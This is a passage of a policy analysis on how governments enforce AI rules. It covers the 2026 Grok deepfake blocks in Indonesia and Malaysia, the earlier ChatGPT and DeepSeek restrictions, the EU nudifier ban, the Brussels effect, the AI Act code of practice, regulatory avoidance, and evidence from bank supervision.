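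For AI companies, the danger of censorship depends on what the local person is responsible for. A representative under the AI Act mostly holds technical documentation, which gives a government little to censor. But if an employee is responsible for a chatbot's answers, a government that can threaten them over fake nude images can also threaten them over what the chatbot tells users about the president.

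## What can a country achieve by blocking an AI product?

A government that cannot reach a company's staff or bank accounts can still block its product, as Brazil did with X, and a block hurts the company's business from the first day. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into X, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Other governments responded to the same harm by sending notices or opening investigations. X announced new limits on Grok four days after the first block, but the timing alone does not prove that the block caused them.

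### What each authority did

At the turn of the year, an X user could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in underwear", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics had analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire". Most of the people were women, and about 2% appeared to be minors.

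Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, recorded most of the official responses up to 16 January.

| January 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | India's IT ministry | Notice to X's chief compliance officer, demanding a report on what X had done |
| 3 and 8 | Malaysia's communications regulator | Notices to X and xAI, demanding safeguards |
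| 5 | Ofcom (UK) | Demand that X explain itself by 9 January |
| 8 | European Commission | Order to keep all documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 10 | Indonesia's communications ministry | Block on Grok |
| 11 | Malaysia's communications regulator | Block on Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom | Formal investigation of X |
| 14 | California's attorney general | Investigation of xAI |
| 15 | Canada's privacy commissioner | Existing investigation of X widened to cover xAI |
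| 26 | European Commission | Formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act |

The laws behind these actions were similar but had different requirements, so X could in principle satisfy one authority and not another. Malaysia relied on a law that makes it a crime to send obscene or grossly offensive content. India invoked its IT rules, which require due diligence from platforms. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks and took proportionate steps to reduce them, and the Canadian commissioner is applying privacy law.

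Malaysia blocked Grok only after its notices to X and xAI had failed. According to Michigan Public (2026), the regulator found that the companies had responded mainly by pointing to tools for reporting abuse, which leave victims to find the pictures themselves. India was also unhappy with X's first reply, but it did not block anything. On 11 January, Indian officials told the press that X had taken down about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts.

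### What X changed, and where

X began restricting Grok before any country blocked it. On 9 January it limited image generation by Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but did not stop the misuse.

X's safety team announced the larger change on 14 January, in a statement that Kapoor quotes. X said it had stopped the Grok account, for all users, from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. It also said it would "geoblock" the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and the like "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Geoblocking means changing or withholding a product according to the user's country.

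Press accounts often merged the two measures. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, wrote that the limit on editing photos applied only where such editing is illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the editing limit applied everywhere and only the limit on generating images varied by country. X's own wording supports the second account.

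The statement had two large gaps. It named no countries, so X decided where such images were illegal. It also covered the Grok account and "Grok in X" without mentioning the separate Grok app and website.

The geoblock is unusual because it depends on what a country's law prohibits, not on whether anyone enforces it. A country with a clear ban and no working regulator could, in theory, get the same protection as Britain, while one with an active regulator but no such ban would get nothing from the geoblock.

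Grok's behaviour also differed from what X had promised. The Washington Times (2026) found the next day that people without a subscription could still edit pictures on X through a button on the image. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested the chatbot on photos of themselves and one another, often warning it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The samples were small and the requests deliberately hard, but they show that the safeguards were unreliable two weeks after the announcement.

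### How the blocks ended

Malaysia lifted its block on Grok on 23 January, after 12 days. *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (Wong, 2026) reports that officials had met X's representatives two days earlier, and that X had confirmed then that the required safeguards were in place. The regulator said it would keep monitoring Grok but did not mention any test of its own in its announcement.

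Indonesia kept Grok blocked for about three weeks, until 1 February. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) reports that X sent the minister a letter setting out stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and an incident procedure. The ministry called the restoration conditional and said it could review the decision at any time, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. Indonesia can therefore point to a specific promise if it wants to block Grok again, but it too had little evidence beyond X's own statements that anything had changed.

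### Did the blocks cause the change?

The timing fits several other explanations equally well. Between 8 and 14 January the Commission also ordered X to preserve evidence, Britain opened an investigation that could end in a fine of 10% of X's worldwide revenue, and California, where xAI has its headquarters, opened another. On 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to enforce their app-store rules against the images. X could have lost far more users from that enforcement than from a block in two countries. Advertisers and the press were watching too. Nobody outside X knows which of these mattered most, and perhaps no single one was necessary.

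The way X changed Grok is some evidence that the blocks were not the main cause. If X had only wanted to get back into Indonesia and Malaysia, it could have restricted Grok just in those countries. Instead, it stopped the editing for everyone and based the other measure on each country's law, not on whether the country had blocked Grok. India, Britain and the EU therefore stood to gain as much from the announcement as the two countries that had acted most forcefully.

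The blocks probably did win narrower concessions from X. Malaysia had sent two notices and received answers it thought inadequate, but ten days after the block, X's representatives met with the ministry. Indonesia obtained a written commitment. Similar concessions to governments that only complained are hard to find, though the takedowns India obtained come close.

A much better test of whether countries that blocked Grok got a safer product would have been to send it the same requests from devices in Malaysia, India, Britain and a country with no relevant law, before and after each announcement. Ofcom planned a test for Britain only. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that researchers would try out X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

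### The British and European cases at the end of 2026

Ofcom's latest update, dated 14 October, gives no results from that test. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case is still open, and Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice, which must come before a fine. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside the duties to protect children from pornography.

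It did so because X had fixed a flaw that, in some circumstances, let accounts without a verified age see pornography X was supposed to hide from them. The flaw wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom has formal powers to demand information, and it found the flaw through its own investigation and got it fixed without a block or a fine. That is a better record of compliance than either blocking country has for Grok.

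The Commission's case was also unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. None of X's three published annual reports mentions Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues from X's corporate and technical structure that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that the reports should have covered it. X could dispute this, and if the Commission doesn't settle the question, platforms will go on deciding for themselves which products to assess.

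Investigations have gone on for more than ten months without reaching a finding, while the blocks took days to impose. Speed is the strongest argument for blocking, especially when each day of delay lets Grok generate more pictures of real people. But the regulators who blocked Grok also closed the matter quickly, and they have published nothing about whether it became safer.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

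Three earlier restrictions had one company and one regulator at a time, so it is easier to see who was responding to whom.

| Product and country | Restriction | When it ended | What the company had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Ban on processing Italians' data, 30 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | New privacy notices, a way to refuse use of one's data for training, an age question |
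| DeepSeek, Italy | Same kind of ban, 30 January 2025 | Not during 2025 | Told the authority that EU law did not apply to it |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | No new downloads from 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 | Stopped one transfer of users' prompts to China, rewrote its privacy policy for Korea |
| Grok, Malaysia | Block, 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | Said its safeguards were in place |
| Grok, Indonesia | Block, 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | Promised improvements in writing |

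Italy's data protection authority banned OpenAI from processing data but did not make internet providers block ChatGPT. In response, OpenAI switched the service off in Italy and refunded subscribers, then restored it 29 days later with the changes listed above. The form for refusing training was open to people across Europe, while the question about age was for Italians. Anyone could check that both existed. OpenAI also had to run a media campaign, but this was due only after the service was back, and OpenAI allegedly never ran it.

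DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, reacted very differently to the same Italian authority. When the authority asked what data it collected and where it stored them, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had by then disappeared from the Italian app stores, although people could still reach the chatbot through its website. DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition authority, which objected that it did not warn users clearly enough about false answers. It agreed to improve the warnings, which cost much less than changing where the data go.

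In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated with the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. It appointed a local agent, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend downloads while it made changes. People who already had the app could keep using it. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included what people typed, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. DeepSeek had stopped sending that text to the affiliate by the time of the report, and the app returned four days after it.

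DeepSeek may have obeyed Korea and ignored Italy because the Korean restriction was milder and came with a list of things to fix, so the company could see how to end it. Italy's demand raised the question of whether EU law covered DeepSeek at all. The company did not want to concede that it did, and conceding this would have exposed it to 27 countries. Korea may also have mattered more to its business. Two countries and one company are too few cases to choose between these explanations. The Korean regulator kept its restriction for ten weeks while it investigated, longer than Indonesia and Malaysia kept theirs, and identified specific problems.

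### What a block cannot do

Users can get around most blocks. A virtual private network makes a phone in Jakarta appear to be in another country, which gets around X's geoblock as easily as a government's. Indonesia and Malaysia also left X running, although people were posting the pictures there, and Grok's account on X reportedly kept answering people in Malaysia. Blocking all of X would have been more effective against this harm but would have cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

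The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected users. They followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks rose. Most of the Italian programmers apparently got around the ban within a week. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, so the harm to users is less clear than the initial drop in output suggests.

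Some markets are too small for a block to matter. Suppose a fix costs a company €4 million and it earns €6 million a year in a country. The fix is worth paying for if the company expects a block to last a year, but a three-month block would cost it only €1.5 million. In a country where it earns €1 million a year, the block would have to last more than four years to justify the fix. If five such countries blocked the product together and one fix satisfied them all, just under ten months would be enough. These sums leave out the users who switch to a rival and never return. Losing them makes a block more powerful, particularly against a chatbot with many close substitutes. A government has much less leverage if companies expect it to lift a block after two weeks.

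A government can also use a block to silence speech. When X faced a possible ban, Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). That is a weak objection to stopping people from making sexual images of children, but a much better one to the powers used to do it. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts because they insulted President Erdoğan. Malaysia's offence of sending "grossly offensive" content covers far more than fake nudes, and rights groups have long complained that the authorities use it against critics.

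The most important safeguard is who decides whether to block a product. Malaysia's regulator ordered the block itself, while in Britain Ofcom has to persuade a court that blocking is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the country. The court requirement protects speech, and is one reason Britain did not block anything in January.

### The EU's ban on "nudification" apps

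The outcry over Grok also led to a new EU-wide rule. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December as part of the AI Act.

The ban in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not sell a general system, such as a chatbot, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it without significant technical changes and it lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. Users break the rule only if they use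 a system to make such material.

It isn't clear that this definition covers many of the pictures Grok produced in January, because people in bikinis or underwear may not be showing "intimate parts". The part about safeguards is easier to check than most of the AI Act's duties, because an official can try the product with a volunteer's photo. Testing for child abuse material is much harder, because producing it is normally a crime even for a tester, unless national law provides a defence.

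Who enforces the EU's ban on AI nudification apps depends on the product. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, names the national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers. But Grok should fall to the AI Office, because it is built into one of the largest platforms. Earlier in the year, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the division of work was not yet fully defined (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

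If the division holds, national authorities will get the small apps, which are the harder part. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images that were live at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's name and portrait next to a link to an app for undressing her. The researchers concluded that most of this harm is on small sites, often outside the EU. They made the count before the ban applied, so repeating it in a year would be a fair test of whether anything changed.

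Sites with no presence in Europe can ignore a large fine, as Clearview can. EU product law allows a national authority to restrict access to a website as a last resort against a serious risk. Blocking may therefore be the main sanction that works for this rule, and each state would have to impose it separately. A site that Italy blocks could stay available in Greece, which in June had still not appointed an authority to deal with deepfakes.

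## When do firms comply everywhere, somewhere or nowhere?

When X changed Grok in January 2026, it applied one restriction to all users and the other only where the images were illegal. Any company that sells in several countries has a similar choice when one of them adopts a strict rule. It can sell one compliant product worldwide or make a compliant version for that country only. It can delay or withdraw the product there. It can restructure so that the rule no longer covers it, or so that a different authority leads its cases. It can also produce the paperwork without changing anything else, or openly refuse to comply, as Clearview does.

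### What the choice costs

A company that has decided to comply in the EU will extend compliance to its other markets if that costs less than running two versions. The cost of extending includes revenue lost abroad, such as advertising income lost by tracking people less, minus any gains from customers who prefer the stricter product. Running two versions adds engineering, testing and staff costs.

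If extending compliance to every market costs €3 million and maintaining two versions costs €5 million, the company saves €2 million by selling one product everywhere. If the costs are reversed, it saves €2 million by keeping two versions, and users outside the EU get nothing from the rule.

This comparison matters only if the company wants to stay in the EU and comply. Suppose it earns €10 million there, complying there costs €4 million, and ignoring the rule would cost €8 million in expected penalties and other losses. The table shows what it has left from the EU business under each choice, in millions of euros.

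| | Extending €3m, two versions €5m | Extending €5m, two versions €3m | As first column, but ignoring the rule costs only €1m | As first column, but EU earnings are €6m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product worldwide | **3** | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Two versions | 1 | **3** | 1 | −3 |
| Ignore the rule | 2 | 2 | **9** | −2 |
| Withdraw from the EU | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The third column has the same rule and compliance costs as the first, but weak enforcement. The company ignores the rule, so nobody benefits inside or outside the EU. A government can't export a rule this way unless it enforces the rule at home. In the last column, the EU market is too small to cover the cost of compliance, so the company leaves.

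### The Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the process by which EU rules become world practice because companies choose to follow them everywhere. She set out five conditions for it, which Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, lists:

- The market is large enough that companies don't want to leave it.
- The regulator has the capacity to write and enforce the rules.
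- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them usually meets the others too.
- The people or things the rules protect can't easily move. A bank can shift money to another country, but European consumers mostly stay in Europe.
- Companies can't cheaply divide their product or conduct between markets.

The AI Act plausibly meets most of these conditions, but regulatory capacity is doubtful, for the reasons given earlier, and divisibility varies from duty to duty. A developer normally trains one model and sells it in many countries, so fixing a safety problem in the model itself fixes it for everyone. People in Brazil can also read the training data summary that the developer publishes for the EU. But the developer can easily switch a chatbot notice or an image filter on or off by country. If Bradford is right, the AI Act's effects on models and published documents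 should spread further than its effects on what users see.

The Brussels Effect has a normative problem and an empirical one. The normative problem is that people outside the EU did not vote for its rules, and some may prefer a cheaper or less restricted product. Bradford replies that EU rules may override ones that are too permissive or poorly enforced, and that in the United States they may offset the political influence of business. That defence is reasonable if American rules are weak because companies lobbied against them, but much less persuasive if American voters want something different.

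Much of the evidence is anecdotes about very large companies. In 2018 Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users worldwide as the GDPR came in. Microsoft extended GDPR-style rights to consumers everywhere, according to AdExchanger's *The GDPR Effect Will Reverberate Way Beyond Europe*. In the same article, a software executive predicted that global companies would apply the most difficult standard "across the board". Several researchers have since checked whether ordinary companies did the same.

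### Did Americans get European privacy rights?

Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 popular websites about once a week from November 2017 to October 2019. For the 357 American and other non-EU sites, Frankenreiter used the version shown to US visitors. The other sites were aimed at Germany and Britain and had to follow the GDPR.

The non-EU sites did react. Their policies grew by about 17% between April and July 2018, compared with 60% for the EU sites. But a longer policy does not necessarily give Americans new rights. Pinterest's American policy, for example, listed the right to see or delete one's data but limited it to users in Europe.

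Coders checked the policies of 150 of the non-EU sites against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, the sites met an average of 2.98 requirements for EU visitors and 1.23 for US visitors. Of the 150 sites, 52 met most of the requirements for Europeans and 10 did so for Americans. Frankenreiter concluded that most sites that improved their policies took steps to keep the new rights from Americans.

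Some companies also withdrew protections they had given users. In April 2018 Airbnb told all users that they could ask it to erase their data. In January 2019 it changed this to users "in certain jurisdictions". Facebook, a standard example of the Brussels effect, asked Europeans to opt in to facial recognition but turned it on automatically for many Americans. Before the GDPR applied, it also moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American one, which put them beyond the reach of GDPR enforcement.

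Frankenreiter then examined which of the 70 non-EU sites that had strengthened their policies gave everyone the same rights. If companies extended rights because keeping two versions was expensive, sites with many EU visitors should have done so more often, and so should small sites, which have fewer users over whom to spread the cost. But the share of EU visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely to extend rights. The estimated probability was about 24% for an online shop with 22 million visits a month, about 40% for one with 113 million, and about 81% for a dating site with 22 million.

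Dating sites probably extended the rights because their customers care a lot about privacy. Large companies may have hoped to persuade American politicians that a new privacy law was unnecessary. Seventy sites are too few to settle this, but the results fit badly with the idea that companies extended the GDPR because separating users by location was too expensive.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, measured what websites did rather than what they promised. Most web pages contact outside companies when they load, for advertising, visitor statistics or video, and these companies can collect data about the visitor. The researchers counted these contacts on 110,706 sites from May 2017 to November 2018 and estimated the immediate change when the GDPR began to apply, after allowing for the existing trend.

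| Website based in | Visitors | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside services | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is evidence of a small, brief Brussels effect. The average site in that group contacted about 15 outside services, so a 2.2% fall is about a third of one service. Within six months the group was using more outside services than before the GDPR. The study had no untouched control group, because the GDPR might have affected any website in the world. Some of the fall may have come from a few advertising companies changing how they worked for all their customers at once, and not from changes the websites made.

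A newer study, *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024), found much more spillover. It compared the policies of 177 firms before and after the GDPR, and 75% used the same policy for their American and European websites. The study found this consistent with firms avoiding the cost of different standards, and found no support for the idea that they feared sanctions. Marotta-Wurgler said in NYU Law's *Catching Spills* that firms were also more likely to offer Americans the protections that were cheap to provide.

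The strongest predictor was a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that compliance staff in Europe pass norms and know-how to their American colleagues. The law may also explain part of this, since the GDPR covers some processing by a firm's EU establishment wherever the users are, and a cautious lawyer might apply it to all users.

The two studies of privacy policies disagree less than it seems. The 75% figure is probably an upper limit on equal treatment, because a firm can show everyone the same document and still reserve rights for Europeans, as Pinterest did. The samples also differ. Frankenreiter studied the most visited websites, while Marotta-Wurgler and Davis chose firms from several markets. The web-tracking research mentioned earlier also found lighter controls outside the EU. On balance, most firms seem to treat users differently by location when that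 is easy.

Researchers could run a similar test on AI by requesting pictures from the same image generators through connections in France and the United States, then counting how many files from each carry the machine-readable marks that the AI Act requires. A developer that has built the marking system pays almost nothing to leave it on everywhere, unless customers outside the EU object to marked images. If many developers switch it off outside the EU, the Brussels effect will be weak even where extending compliance costs little.

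### Who signed the EU's code of practice

Companies have at least declared how they mean to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice, drafted by 13 independent experts and published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two cover duties of all developers of general-purpose models, while the third covers only the most advanced models. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign must show it another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

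Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) now lists 21 full signatories and one partial one.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 14 others |
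| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others |

Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said the chapters other than the one on safety and security would harm innovation, and that the copyright chapter overreached. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign lose the legal certainty the code gives signatories.

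The cost condition may explain why xAI objected to copyright rules and not to safety testing. A developer can't easily leave a book out of its model for Europeans only, so if it accepts European limits on training data, it has to train a second model or apply the limits to the one it sells everywhere. Safety testing is also hard to limit to one market, but advanced developers already do much of it, so extending it costs them little.

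Companies that signed the EU code of practice promised to follow it, but refusing to sign did not break the law. Meta, which refused, has the same legal duties as Google, which signed, and may meet them another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. In the earlier formula, signing therefore lowers both the chance of detection and the size of the fine, which gives even a developer that expects to fall short a reason to sign. The Commission could not yet enforce the duties when the companies signed, so what signatories have done since August 2026 is better evidence of compliance than the list of signatories.

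### Products held back from Europe

Companies have also delayed AI products in the EU or left it out of their licences.

| Product | What the company did | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Left the EU out of its wide release in May 2023 | The Irish data protection authority wanted more information on privacy | Launched in the EU in July 2023 with more information and controls for users |
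| Meta's AI assistant | Put off its European launch in June 2024 | The Irish authority had asked Meta not to train on Europeans' posts yet | Launched in March 2025 with text features only |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Held back from the EU in June 2024 | Apple said the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, could force it to weaken security | Arrived around the start of April 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Refused a licence to people and companies based in the EU from September 2024 | Meta called European regulation unpredictable | Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025 |

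Most of these were delays, not withdrawals, and none of the companies gave the AI Act as its main reason. The Act's duties on general-purpose models did not yet apply. Apple's dispute was about competition law, and Meta's concern with Llama was reportedly the GDPR and European training data.

Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the obstacle. If Europeans blame Brussels for a missing feature, politicians may loosen the rules. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones without any change to the text of the Digital Markets Act, so the law had not made the product impossible. But Apple may have spent the delay working out how to comply, and delaying is sensible when a rule's meaning is uncertain. Google's delay is the easiest to defend as a regulatory success, because users got something from it.

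The Llama exclusion applied to developers based in the EU but not to people who used finished products, so an American company could build on the model and sell to Germans while a German start-up could not build on it. Tencent's licences for some of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a licence does little to keep the model out of excluded places, since anyone can copy the file. The exclusion probably helps the developer argue that it never offered the model in the EU, which makes this strategy similar to restructuring.

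### Restructuring to fall outside the rule

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, catalogue ways firms might reduce their duties under the AI Act without openly breaking it. They call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. Avoision must obey the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and save the firm money. They sort the techniques by how much of the law the firm escapes.

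| What the firm tries to change | Legal questions it exploits | Earlier parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI Act applies at all | Is the product an "AI system"? Is its output used in the EU? | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which rules on genetic modification did not cover |
| Whether an exemption applies | Is the work only scientific research? Is the model open source? | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
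| Which category it falls into | Is the system high-risk? Does the model pose systemic risk? Is the firm the provider or only a user? | Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck under environmental rules |

A firm could argue, for example, that its software only advises a human who makes the decision, and so lacks the autonomy required by the definition of an AI system. If the human nearly always follows the advice, applicants and patients face the same risk as before. To avoid the heavier duties on high-risk systems, a firm could also describe a product for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education. The third row also covers firms that pass responsibility along a supply chain. Providers have the heaviest duties, so a developer gains by defining its product's intended use narrowly, and a customer gains by keeping its changes to the product small enough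 that it doesn't become a provider.

Yew and colleagues offer few real examples because they wrote before most of the AI Act applied. Some of the techniques they describe may fail. According to its preamble, the Act reaches foreign companies to prevent circumvention. A product's intended purpose under the Act depends partly on the provider's sales material, so a company that advertises to schools will struggle to claim that educational use is incidental. No court has yet ruled on most of these questions.

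National authorities will be the first to interpret the rules for high-risk systems. An authority with experienced lawyers may reject an argument that an overstretched one accepts. The overstretched authority may also never hear the argument, because a firm that considers itself exempt has little reason to contact the regulator. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, sees a related risk in national "sandboxes", where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. If countries run them differently, companies may shop around for the most convenient one. But a company that completes a sandbox still has to prove that it complies, which limits what it can gain by shopping around.

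### Which firms are most likely to comply?

Large firms can spread the cost of compliance more easily. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate of up to €400,000 to make one AI system comply with the AI Act. That is 40% of revenue for a firm that earns €1 million a year in the EU, and 0.004% for one that earns €10 billion. Large firms also have more lawyers, who can help them comply or avoid complying. Liu (2024) studied 2,371 listed US firms over seven years and found that those with larger legal departments cut their data processing by 11% after the GDPR, relative to the others. Their sales fell by 1.2%, which seems to be a cost of compliance.

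Peukert and colleagues found the opposite pattern among websites. Less popular sites cut outside services the most, and the world's thousand most visited sites generally changed less, though the sample included only 599 of them. A small site can quickly remove an advertising tool, while a large one may depend on it or have lawyers who can justify keeping it. Being large therefore probably helps firms comply most with duties that require documents and specialists, as many of the AI Act's do.

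The revenue a firm has at stake in a market should determine whether it stays there, as in the last column of the first table. Revenue seems to matter less for whether the firm extends that market's rules to people elsewhere. Frankenreiter found that the share of European visitors did not predict this, but Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that having an office in Europe did.

Business customers probably push firms towards compliance, since a bank that builds on another company's model needs the developer's documentation to meet its own duties. IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow sell mainly to businesses, and all three signed the code. Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, refused. Google also earns most of its money from advertising but signed, and it has a large cloud business whose customers would ask for this documentation.

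The effect of a firm's home country is harder to see. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, yet most of the big American developers signed anyway. No major Chinese developer has signed. Several publish their models' weights, and the AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk, so these developers may gain less from signing. Chinese developers may also earn little in Europe. DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's data protection regulator but not with Italy's, so its nationality alone can't explain where it complies.

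## Does a central enforcer even out the differences?

If a single authority enforced the rule everywhere, a company could not obey one country's regulator and ignore another's. The EU has moved toward central enforcement for online platforms and now for part of the AI Act. The best evidence that the choice of enforcer matters comes from American banks, which federal and state officials take turns examining under the same rules.

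### The same bank, two examiners

An American bank can operate under a national or a state licence. A state-licensed bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Since the mid-1990s, the two regulators have usually taken turns examining the bank, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on factors such as capital, loan quality and management. A worse rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and stop it from merging.

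Comparing lenient and strict regulators is normally difficult because banks can choose the licence that suits them. The rotation avoids this problem because the calendar determines who examines a bank, whatever its condition. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the rotation to compare the ratings that both kinds of examiner gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

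| | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Share of downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Share of all upgrades | 45% | 55% |

A bank's rating therefore tended to get worse after a federal examination and partly recover after the next state examination. The gap was widest for the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion.

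Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits during federal turns, although they did not lend less. These changes were small, and some banks began to adjust their books two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. But the law and the bank were the same in both kinds of turn, so the difference must come from the enforcer.

States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government's rescue money after the 2008 crisis. Banks with a wider gap between their past federal and state ratings were also more likely to get into serious trouble later. This suggests that the federal examiners were not simply too harsh, though Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the findings are correlations. The difference in ratings itself is hard to dispute because of the rotation.

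They tested three explanations for the leniency:

- **Local interests.** The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider where unemployment was one standard deviation higher. A state official who is hard on a bank in a recession may cost the state jobs and loans.
- **Resources.** States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank and the budget relative to the banks' assets made no clear difference, which resembles the weak effect of money in Germany.
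- **Corruption.** States with more convictions of corrupt officials were no more lenient. Nor were those whose examiners often left for jobs in finance. They were in fact stricter, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that their examiners were better. That reading is plausible, but one figure can't measure both the quality of the staff and the temptation to please a future employer.

Local interests had the largest effect, and they could easily affect AI law too. An authority in a country that hopes to keep its only successful AI developer has a similar reason to be lenient. But the effect may be a different size for AI, because examiners visit every bank on a schedule and no authority visits AI companies that way.

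### When Europe's largest banks changed supervisor

In November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the euro area's most significant banks, while national authorities continued to supervise the rest. This is closer to what the EU is doing with AI than the American rotation is, but it is a weaker test because the ECB took banks mainly for their size, and large banks may have changed for other reasons.

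The banks that moved to ECB supervision became more cautious. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017) found that they cut lending more than other banks around the time of the change, to shrink their balance sheets and raise their capital ratios. *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision* (Avignone and Reghezza, 2021) compared 746 banks between 2011 and 2018 and found that credit risk fell more under the ECB. Some of this caution may have been preparation for the ECB's one-off review of the big banks' books before it took over.

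*Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024) uses credit registers from 15 European countries to study lending to individual firms. Banks supervised by the ECB lent less to firms that were already behind on their loans and more to sound ones. The effects were stronger for banks operating in countries under financial stress. This is the best sign in these studies that a central enforcer narrows differences, because ECB supervision seems to have changed lending most where conditions were worst.

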